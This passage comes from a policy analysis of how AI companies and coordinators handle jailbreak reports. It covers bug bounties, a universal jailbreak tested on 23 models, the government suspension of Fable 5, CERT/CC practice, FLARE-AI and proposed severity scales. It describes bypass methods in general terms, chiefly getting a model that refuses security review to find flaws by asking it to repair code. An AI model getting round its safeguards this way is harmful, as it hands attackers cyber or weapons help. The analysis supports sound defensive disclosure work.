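OpenAI's equivalent ran for limited periods until July 2026, when the company made it permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt to get answers to five biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. A fixed test like this leaves less to the company's judgement than Anthropic's sliding scale. However, the NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

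Neither bounty covers cyberattacks. Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5 at the end of June 2026. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. OpenAI has a public programme for safety problems, such as prompt injections that take over a user's agent. It excluded jailbreaks from this programme, but said it might consider other flaws case by case if they led directly to harm and had a specific fix (OpenAI, 2026).

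Anyone can use the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page to report universal jailbreaks concerning biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is therefore too strong for Anthropic. When Anthropic introduced the form, though, it asked for jailbreaks that people had found on public platforms or forums (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Anthropic also gives an email address for jailbreaks in the rules of its ordinary security bounty. In those rules, it promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations, but the rules also put jailbreaks out of scope, so it is unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak could rely on the promise.

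Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme for AI flaws but still encourages people to report them, according to the trade news site SecurityWeek. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's two reporting tools, a "thumbs-down" button with a few labels, such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither let them describe how a jailbreak worked, and Google warned on the form that it might take no action. xAI told researchers to send jailbreaks to a safety email address and limited its bounty to product security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Meta excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme too.

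The order in which a finder contacts the companies could therefore matter. Someone who joins Anthropic's biology bounty first will need Anthropic's consent before warning anyone else. Starting with the companies that require no NDA avoids this problem, but the finder may get no reply and may have no way to explain the method.

Testing can also carry legal risk. Companies' usage policies forbid seeking harmful answers, and the legal protection they offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks they have excluded. Even an established organisation has limited influence. Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not promise to act.

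Smaller AI companies often have even less in place. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (USENIX Security 2026), Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that make AI products and found that 36% had no disclosure policy and only 18% (48 companies) mentioned AI risks in one. Of the policies that addressed jailbreaks, only 27% put them in scope, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 90% for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers.

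Piao and colleagues classified 46 of the companies, mostly model developers, as actively explaining which AI flaws they accept. Another 115 did not mention AI reports, and 103 rejected them or had no reporting channel. The policies also fit poorly with the problems people encounter, since most public incidents in the study involved harmful content while companies concentrated on technical flaws.

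### Why companies exclude jailbreaks or keep them secret

In its earlier rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI said that safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Google has similarly said that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as Peng and colleagues showed. Both positions have some support, since defenders can block some attacks, but doing so does not remove the weakness behind them.

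In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google also notes a practical problem, which is that the same input may not produce the same answer twice. When staff cannot reproduce a jailbreak, they do not know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the harmful answer appears only once in every hundred attempts. Angell and colleagues found the same kind of variation in their experiments. A company could deal with this by setting a minimum success rate, as OpenAI already does for prompt injections, which must work at least half the time to qualify. A universal jailbreak reliable enough to worry about should pass such a test easily.

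The main argument for secrecy is that criminals could use a jailbreak before the company has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but think permanent NDAs mostly protect companies' reputations. FAR.AI's results suggest that attackers can adapt old techniques and use them on other models, which is some reason to keep a jailbreak's text secret even after a fix. It is a much weaker reason not to disclose, in general terms, that the weakness existed and how long the company took to fix it.

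Strict secrecy may also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company about its own flaws, especially when they might not be paid. Many people who find jailbreaks publish them on social media instead. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, some might sell jailbreaks on a black market.

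Fear of lawsuits could also lead companies to avoid reports. Legal scholars have warned that a developer's records of its models' risks might later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this may explain why some companies do not reply, but they have no direct evidence that it does.

### A jailbreak that worked on many models

Barton-Cooper had tried to report a shared weakness before writing about the problem. In August 2025, while working on monitors that detect hidden misbehaviour by AI agents, Barton-Cooper built software that made a language model write realistic examples for training the monitors, and planned to publish the code. On 9 September, Barton-Cooper began to wonder whether an attacker could adapt the software's instructions. Within two or three hours, the instructions had become a universal jailbreak that worked reliably on one model. About three days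 of testing showed that it also worked, unchanged, on two other leading models out of four.

Barton-Cooper later tested the prompt on 23 models from seven developers, using 179 harmful requests. On the nine most vulnerable models, an automated judge gave 84% to 100% of the answers the highest score for harmful help. Anthropic's newer models resisted the prompt completely. Only the prompt's combination of already public techniques was new, and it had come about by accident in a tool for safety research. A reviewer checking that tool for misuse might easily have missed the danger.

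Barton-Cooper started reporting the jailbreak to the affected companies in September 2025, using personal contacts when a company had no official channel. In October, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Later Grok models resisted the prompt much better, but SpaceXAI has not confirmed whether it acted on the report, so the improvement may have come from other work. Some developers fixed the weakness, but others later released new models that still had it.

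Someone who reports a jailbreak and gets no reply cannot tell whether the company is working on a fix, which makes it hard to decide how long to wait before publishing. In 2026, Barton-Cooper published the results for each model and named the general techniques, but withheld the prompt and how it combined them. Affected companies and AI safety institutes could ask for a fuller version. Barton-Cooper recognised that naming the most vulnerable models might direct attackers to them, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard, but judged that the public and defenders needed to know.

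Total secrecy would probably not have protected the companies for long. Another person independently developed a jailbreak based on similar techniques and published it soon after Barton-Cooper's discovery, as one might expect when many models share a weakness.

Piao and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to warn several companies, in which Boucher and colleagues reported that invisible changes to a text could disrupt many commercial language systems. The warning also received little response, and most of the providers did not fix the flaw at the time.

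### Sharing between companies

Developers can warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that began work in July 2023. All its member companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had signed an agreement to share information by March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three subjects:

- **Vulnerabilities**, including jailbreaks and other ways to bypass a model's safeguards.
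- **Threats**, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The agreement is voluntary and covers only serious risks to national security and public safety. Before signing it, members had tested information sharing with material they already planned to publish. For example, the Forum helped Anthropic notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was going to publish. Competitors needed legal protection before they could exchange more sensitive material, because sharing might otherwise reveal trade secrets or break antitrust law.

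The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories", and that this has helped them improve their safeguards. They have also used the agreement to develop shared guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve good or bad purposes. The Forum did not say how many jailbreaks were shared, companies warned or weaknesses fixed, so outsiders cannot tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member usually reaches the others, or how quickly.

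Only members could take part, so an independent finder could not use the Forum to report a jailbreak to several companies at once. Companies outside the Forum would also miss any warning shared within it. The February update announced a trial of sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies. This could bring warnings to more developers, but an independent finder would still have to persuade one of them to pass the report on.

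### The suspension of Fable 5

The best-known jailbreak report of 2026 took a different route because the jailbreak was found by Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

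Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 with software that contained known flaws. Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to review the researchers' report, described the test in a blog post. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that the model refused to review the software for security problems but wrote repairs when the researchers asked it to fix the code. They then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. An attacker might use the same approach to find flaws, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

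*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

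Accounts of 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone. The US government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground",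 because it relied on powers never designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet.

The government probably had other concerns besides the jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites reports that officials also feared unauthorised Chinese access. Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos than the 111 on a government-approved list. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that this had damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

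### How serious was the jailbreak?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers almost nothing new. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already known. It also said that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, and that it had never claimed Fable 5 was immune to narrower ones. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases.

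The government took the report more seriously, saying it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber abilities. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. A person familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the directive by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the report as isolated.

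This concern would be reasonable if Amazon's technique unlocked the ability that made Mythos unusual, because a bypass that does little harm on a weak model could be dangerous on a strong one. Mythos was notable for finding several flaws and combining them into a complete attack without human help, but the technique, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock that ability.

Moussouris thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report. She argued that defenders need AI to repair code and test the repairs, so any attempt to block the technique would make the model less useful to them. About 100 security professionals, from companies including Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They pointed out that people already used other models, including Chinese ones, for similar work. But Moussouris's review did little to settle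 the argument with officials, because Anthropic had chosen her as its reviewer and, according to an unnamed source who spoke to Axios, the administration regarded her as a political opponent.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, did not take a side on severity. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) attributes the crisis partly to the lack of a standing process to reproduce a jailbreak, test it on other models and assess its danger. It also points out that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, as Anthropic disclosed at launch. Fable 5's safeguards were strong, but the government already had reason to expect that someone would get past them.

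Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all identified the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight models tested, including Anthropic's much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

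These results strongly support the view that withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. They do not show that one jailbreak worked on several developers' models. Anthropic had said in June that other models could find the flaws without any bypass, so those models allowed what Fable 5's stricter safeguards were meant to block. Testing whether an attack transfers can therefore give a very different result from testing whether it gives attackers anything new.

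### The return of Fable 5

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the suspension, but the talks stalled within days. On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the suspension.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also rejected more harmless requests during ordinary programming, the kind of problem Moussouris had predicted. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, although Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. This makes sense if the aim is to restrict only the abilities that set Fable 5 apart, but the fix did not remove the reported ability from Anthropic's products. According to Anthropic,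 researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, stated the terms for lifting the controls. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to watch for and deal with security risks, contribute to standards for later models, and report any malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains why this programme is much more open than the one for biology.

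Anthropic also promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it built in response. Its published commitments did not include notifying other developers whose models might have the same weakness.

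## What disclosure rules have been proposed, and would they cover a shared weakness?

Most of the proposed rules would help someone disclose a working jailbreak that affects several companies' models. They would help much less with disclosing an explanation of why such a jailbreak works, and hardly at all with a general finding that models resemble each other. The proposals are still drafts, recommendations or early versions, and most borrow from a disclosure system that software companies have used for decades.

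### How software vendors handle a flaw they share

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has passed reports of software flaws to the companies that can fix them since 1988. CERT/CC normally handles a case in five steps:

1. Someone reports a flaw. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or staff lack time.
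2. CERT/CC contacts the vendor and sets an embargo, typically 45 days from the first attempt at contact.
3. The vendor develops a fix, with CERT/CC's help if necessary. If possible, they give it privately to other companies whose products depend on it.
4. One or two weeks before publication, CERT/CC sends the vendor and the finder a draft advisory for comment.
5. On the agreed date, CERT/CC publishes the advisory, and the vendor and finder usually publish their own.

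Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw after 45 days, even if no fix exists. It has found that when people see no responsible disclosure, they often publish a flaw themselves to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires hard changes, such as a new industry standard. Before publishing, it may also tell outside experts and vendors whose products are unaffected, if it trusts them and they can help solve the problem. The finder remains free to publish at any time, unlike someone who has signed an AI company's NDA.

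CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD*, a guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, describes two kinds of cases with several vendors. In a vertical supply chain, many products contain the same faulty component, so one vendor writes the fix and the others install it. In a horizontal supply chain, several vendors have built the same flaw into their own products, and each has to write its own fix. Horizontal cases are rarer and harder to coordinate. A 2002 case involving a protocol for managing network equipment is still among the most complex that CERT/CC has handled. In another, more than 23,000 Android apps had a flaw that let attackers intercept supposedly secure connections, and CERT/CC had to deal with thousands of vendors.

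A jailbreak that works on separately trained models is a horizontal case, because each developer has to retrain or filter its own model. If companies have built products on one open-weight model, the case is vertical. The original developer can release a safer version, but every company then has to adopt it. A widely shared weakness could involve both.

The number of companies also affects how long a secret can last. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that an embargo becomes much more likely to fail as more parties join, and recommends a shorter one for large cases. If each organisation had an independent 2% chance of leaking the flaw, to take an illustrative figure, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with ten organisations (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 64% with 50. The number of developers affected by a weakness shared across AI models is therefore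 a reason for a short embargo, even though a cause in how everyone trains models is a reason for a long one.

Vendors also finish their fixes at different times. Publishing a fix as soon as it is ready exposes the customers of slower vendors, but waiting leaves the vendor's own customers at risk. CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* offers no single right answer. Coordinators remind vendors that they will probably work together again, and that those who repeatedly publish early may be left out of later cases. Sometimes coordinators do not notify a vendor they distrust. The conflict should be milder for hosted AI models, since a company can tighten a filter on its own servers without announcing what the filter blocks.

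CERT/CC has already applied this system to jailbreaks. On 25 April 2025 it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which explained in general terms how two techniques worked against several companies' AI services. CERT/CC also published a statement from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which said it would keep improving its model's protections. So a route for reporting shared jailbreaks existed more than four months before Barton-Cooper found one and began contacting companies separately.

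However, the system fits AI models imperfectly. An early report on machine-learning vulnerabilities by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that patches often fix only part of a vulnerability and may be expensive or reduce performance. CSET therefore wanted disclosures to focus more on limiting harm and to inform users as well as vendors, because users would have to make more of the security decisions.

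CSET also recommended that disclosures include working attacks more often, because defenders could not easily tell whether a model was vulnerable without trying an attack on it, and because attacks on machine learning were then too unreliable to pose much practical danger. The first reason still holds, but FAR.AI's results show that some jailbreaks now work reliably on several companies' products, so publishing them is much riskier than it was.

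### Standard reports and legal protection

In March 2025, 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and other fields proposed a flaw-reporting system designed for AI. Longpre and Appel summarised the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They were particularly concerned about "transferable" flaws, which often appear in several similar systems, because many researchers report such a flaw to only one developer or to nobody.

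Under the plan, someone who finds a flaw would complete a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and names the policy it violates. If the flaw produces harmful answers, the report should also state how often they occur. This would help with jailbreaks that work only some of the time, which a company might otherwise test once and dismiss.

Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they had broken the testing rules. They would also accept anonymous reports and extend their bounties from security flaws to safety problems. This would remove some of the legal risk in testing.

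The part most relevant to a shared weakness is a new Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send each report to everyone who might need to act, including developers, companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn about the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

People from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd, wrote the plan. None came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and taking part did not commit the writers' employers to anything. Longpre and Appel also noted that a transferable flaw makes it riskier to spread a report before everyone has a fix, and that no one has a complete list of the products that use a given model. Even a well-run centre would probably miss some of the companies it needed to warn.

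### FLARE-AI

Several of the same people have since helped build FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for sending one report to many organisations. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, incident databases and security bodies, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

The 12 systems had little in common. Only three accepted anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations in some way. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Organisations that receive reports said they needed to know whether a flaw was already public, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included that question. Many AI researchers did not know which companies accepted reports, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. This may explain why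 the April 2025 advisory did not become a familiar model for others.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange some jailbreaks privately, but someone who finds a shared flaw cannot rely on one company to warn the others. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimated that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026).

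FLARE-AI replaces those forms with one:

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the finder to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting a report.
2. The finder completes six required fields, with up to 30 available for more detail.
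3. The software suggests recipients, based mainly on the systems that the finder has named.
4. The finder downloads the report and chooses who should receive it.

The deliberately broad definition of a flaw covers any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, even if the policy is only implicit. Jailbreaks clearly qualify, so someone who finds one would not face the exclusions in most companies' bounty rules.

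The suggested recipients may not include every affected company, because someone who has tried a jailbreak on two models may not know that it works on eight others. CERT/CC could fill this gap. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can pass from FLARE-AI into CERT/CC's own case system, where its staff and the institute's AI security team can review them and arrange disclosure among the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the institute who advised the project, said that a person reporting a flaw does not usually check whether other vendors "share the same structural weakness".

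CERT/CC's 45-day policy would presumably also apply to any report it accepted. FLARE-AI itself sets no deadline. By default, it does not store reports, partly because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. But this leaves it without a central record it could use to pursue companies that fail to respond.

The tool was released on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its developers had asked security researchers to test early versions by filing reports on real flaws they had already found, but had not measured whether the tool increased reporting or led to faster fixes. They acknowledged that large companies might find it easier than small ones to process the reports automatically. The tool may therefore be less useful to small companies, which already have the least developed disclosure policies and most need help.

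### An independent clearinghouse

A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed reforms that would put more pressure on developers. Developers would accept reports all year, publish their criteria for severity, and regularly share jailbreaks and defences with each other. They could still use NDAs to keep harmful answers and complete prompts secret. But the finder could describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.

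People who find jailbreaks could ask an independent expert to review a company's judgement of severity. If the company overruled the expert, a senior leader would have to approve the decision, and the company would include it in published statistics. This would make it harder for a company to keep calling serious jailbreaks minor.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually move most of these tasks to a clearinghouse independent of the developers. It would

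- accept reports throughout the year and check the identity of the people who submit them,
- judge severity by one set of criteria, with outside specialists checking whether the harmful answers are accurate,
- notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and
- pay and credit the finder, then publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

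It could also securely store examples of attacks for developers to use in training their filters. That would substantially help companies that learn about a weakness from someone else's product, since Peng and colleagues found that a few examples of a jailbreak could help a filter block many similar ones.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to an older norm of a few months for the embargo but do not specify a number of days. A few months would be far longer than Sangfor needs to update its filter, but perhaps too short for a developer that has to retrain a model. A single deadline would be hard to justify unless the clearinghouse decided whether the embargo was meant to give companies time to block the known attack or to remove the weakness behind it.

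The identity checks would make it easier to enforce confidentiality, but they could deter people who fear legal action. FLARE-AI accepts anonymous reports for this reason. The rewards would also depend on funding from participating companies. A company that disliked its published figures could leave, and those that currently exclude jailbreaks from their bounties might never join. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the Frontier Model Forum, CNAS, SecureBio and Guidelight have made overlapping proposals, but developers may still be unwilling to pay.

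The publication rule also carries a risk. Results from Gleave's own organisation suggest that a general description released after the embargo might be enough for someone to attack a model that its developer had not fixed.

### A government process

CNAS recommends that the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA) run a standing process for jailbreaks. Staff would reproduce a reported attack, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry. They would then assess its severity, share information within the government and decide when to make it public.

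This proposal deals most directly with transfer, because the people who receive a report would look for other vulnerable models themselves. CNAS would judge severity by four criteria:

- how many kinds of harmful request the jailbreak works for,
- whether it works only for a single exchange, for a longer conversation or for an agent carrying out an extended task,
- how dangerous the unlocked abilities are, and
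- how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

Depending on the assessment, the response might range from patching one jailbreak to restricting a model to verified users or withdrawing it from the public. The government could also strengthen likely targets, which would help even if some developers did nothing. CNAS also recommends monthly meetings between the two agencies and model developers to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

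A permanent team could have compared several models before the government restricted Fable 5. However, CNAS does not propose a deadline for publication, so officials could keep a weakness secret indefinitely. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it might have reason to want some weaknesses left open. US agencies could test a Chinese open-weight model but could not make its developer respond.

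### A common scale of severity

The scale that Anthropic and its partners began drafting after the Fable 5 suspension is meant to let companies and governments compare cyber jailbreaks in the same terms. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from 0, for a finding that is merely informational, to 4, for a critical one. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic proposes scoring a jailbreak on four criteria and adding up the scores:

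- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which it works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted finder has kept confidential, can score 0.

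If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total gives a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if it is worse when combined with other known jailbreaks, or if developers will need a long time to fix it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a current model to find the same flaw is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it and the attacker gains nothing.

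This comparison would have made the argument over Fable 5 more precise, since other models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report without a jailbreak. But the scale does not specify who scores the attacks, and developers grading attacks on their own models would have an incentive to choose a generous baseline.

The scale also has no score for the number of companies affected. A jailbreak that works for five kinds of cyberattack counts as equally broad whether it works on one model or on ten companies' models. The baseline could even make a shared jailbreak look less serious. Suppose one prompt gets ten companies' models to write equally dangerous malware. Each company could argue that its model adds nothing, because attackers can get the malware from the other nine. All ten might then report CJS-0, although the prompt had given attackers an ability that none of them meant to provide.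 Assessors could avoid this by scoring the jailbreak once for the whole industry, against what attackers could do without the jailbreak.

The allowance for weaknesses that take a long time to fix suits shared properties. However, raising the level is optional and is possible only after a jailbreak has passed the test of capability gain.

### Announcing a weakness but not the method

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not give the details (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

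The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. They urged others to switch to those standards and moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

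Users can act on this warning without knowing what is wrong, because a replacement already exists. Language models seldom have such a replacement. If the same weakness affected every leading model, users would have no obviously safer kind of model to switch to. Developers could add filters or limit access to dangerous abilities, but they would need to know something about the weakness to choose the right measures.

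Saying so little also encouraged speculation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes a "messy and confusing" process. The government had referred to the discoveries on 2 December, three days before the companies' statement, and in the meantime people online made increasingly alarming guesses. Some feared that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. CERT/CC advises vendors to give a clear and accurate account when a flaw attracts attention, which is difficult if they cannot say what the flaw affects.

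Anthropic had been much more open in July about two other discoveries. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on a proposed digital signature system and another on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the methods put nobody at immediate risk. Under the same rule, researchers could publish a finding about AI models if it applied only to old or experimental ones, but a shared property may well extend to current models they have not tested.

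Both companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that secrecy may not last. CERT/CC recommends that vendors consider speeding up their work when a second person independently reports a flaw, since attackers might find it just as easily. But the cryptography statement gives no date for publishing the details, and no outside coordinator has announced one. The companies and the US government will decide when to publish the details, and until then users have to rely on a warning they cannot check.

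### Three findings, six sets of rules

Three real findings help test what each set of rules would cover. Barton-Cooper's 2025 jailbreak was a working prompt, Arditi and colleagues' paper on the refusal direction gave an explanation, and Koepke and colleagues' comparison of language models produced a general result about similarity.

The table shows where each finding would go, when the public would learn about it and who would judge its severity.

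| Rules | Working prompt | Explanation | Similarity result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC's current practice | Affected developers; normally 45 days; CERT/CC decides whether to take the case | Possibly the same, with more time if the fix is hard | CERT/CC would probably decline it |
| Coordination centre described by Longpre and Appel | Everyone who may need to act; delay set for each case; tags to help set priorities | Covered if the finder can demonstrate a violation of policy | No clear place |
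| FLARE-AI | Recipients chosen by the finder; no deadline of its own; recipients judge severity | Accepted under the broad definition of a flaw | At most a possible hazard, with no deadline |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | All affected developers and relevant government bodies; limited embargo; common criteria | Covered mainly as part of a jailbreak report | No clear place |
| CNAS's government process | CAISI and the NSA; no deadline; four criteria | Could come up at the monthly meetings, but graded only with an attack | Could come up at the monthly meetings, but not graded |
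| Anthropic's draft scale | No recipient or deadline; CJS-0 to CJS-4 for cyber jailbreaks | Not graded without an attack | Not graded |

All of the rules apply to the working prompt in some way, and several could be used together. Barton-Cooper could have submitted one report through FLARE-AI, CERT/CC could have set the deadline, and specialists could have judged the severity. The clearinghouse would handle all three tasks. Anthropic's scale would cover only the prompt's use for cyberattacks, so a chemical weapon request would need different criteria.

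The explanation is harder to handle. The refusal direction fits FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw because it is a condition that lets people bypass a model's safety rules. CERT/CC could have told the developers of the affected open-weight models and waited 45 days before making it public. The developers could have used that time to change how they trained later models, but they could not have repaired copies that people had already downloaded.

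Severity would also have been hard to judge. People could already remove refusals by retraining a model, so an assessor in 2024 who used Anthropic's test of capability gain might have given the finding the lowest score. That score would not have reflected the effect of the free tool that later automated the removal, unless someone had reassessed the finding when the tool appeared.

The lack of a recipient and a deadline is probably reasonable for the similarity result. Developers could not patch the resemblance between their models, and defenders need to know about it to build monitors that work on more than one model. If someone turned the resemblance into a method that worked on particular systems, as Jha and colleagues did with text embeddings, that method would be worth reporting even if the original result was not.

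An explanation without a working attack falls between these cases, and none of the proposals includes a test designed for it. Assessors could compare the attacks that testers build with and without the explanation. If it helped the testers a great deal, the explanation would deserve its own embargo, even if the researchers who found it had never written a jailbreak.
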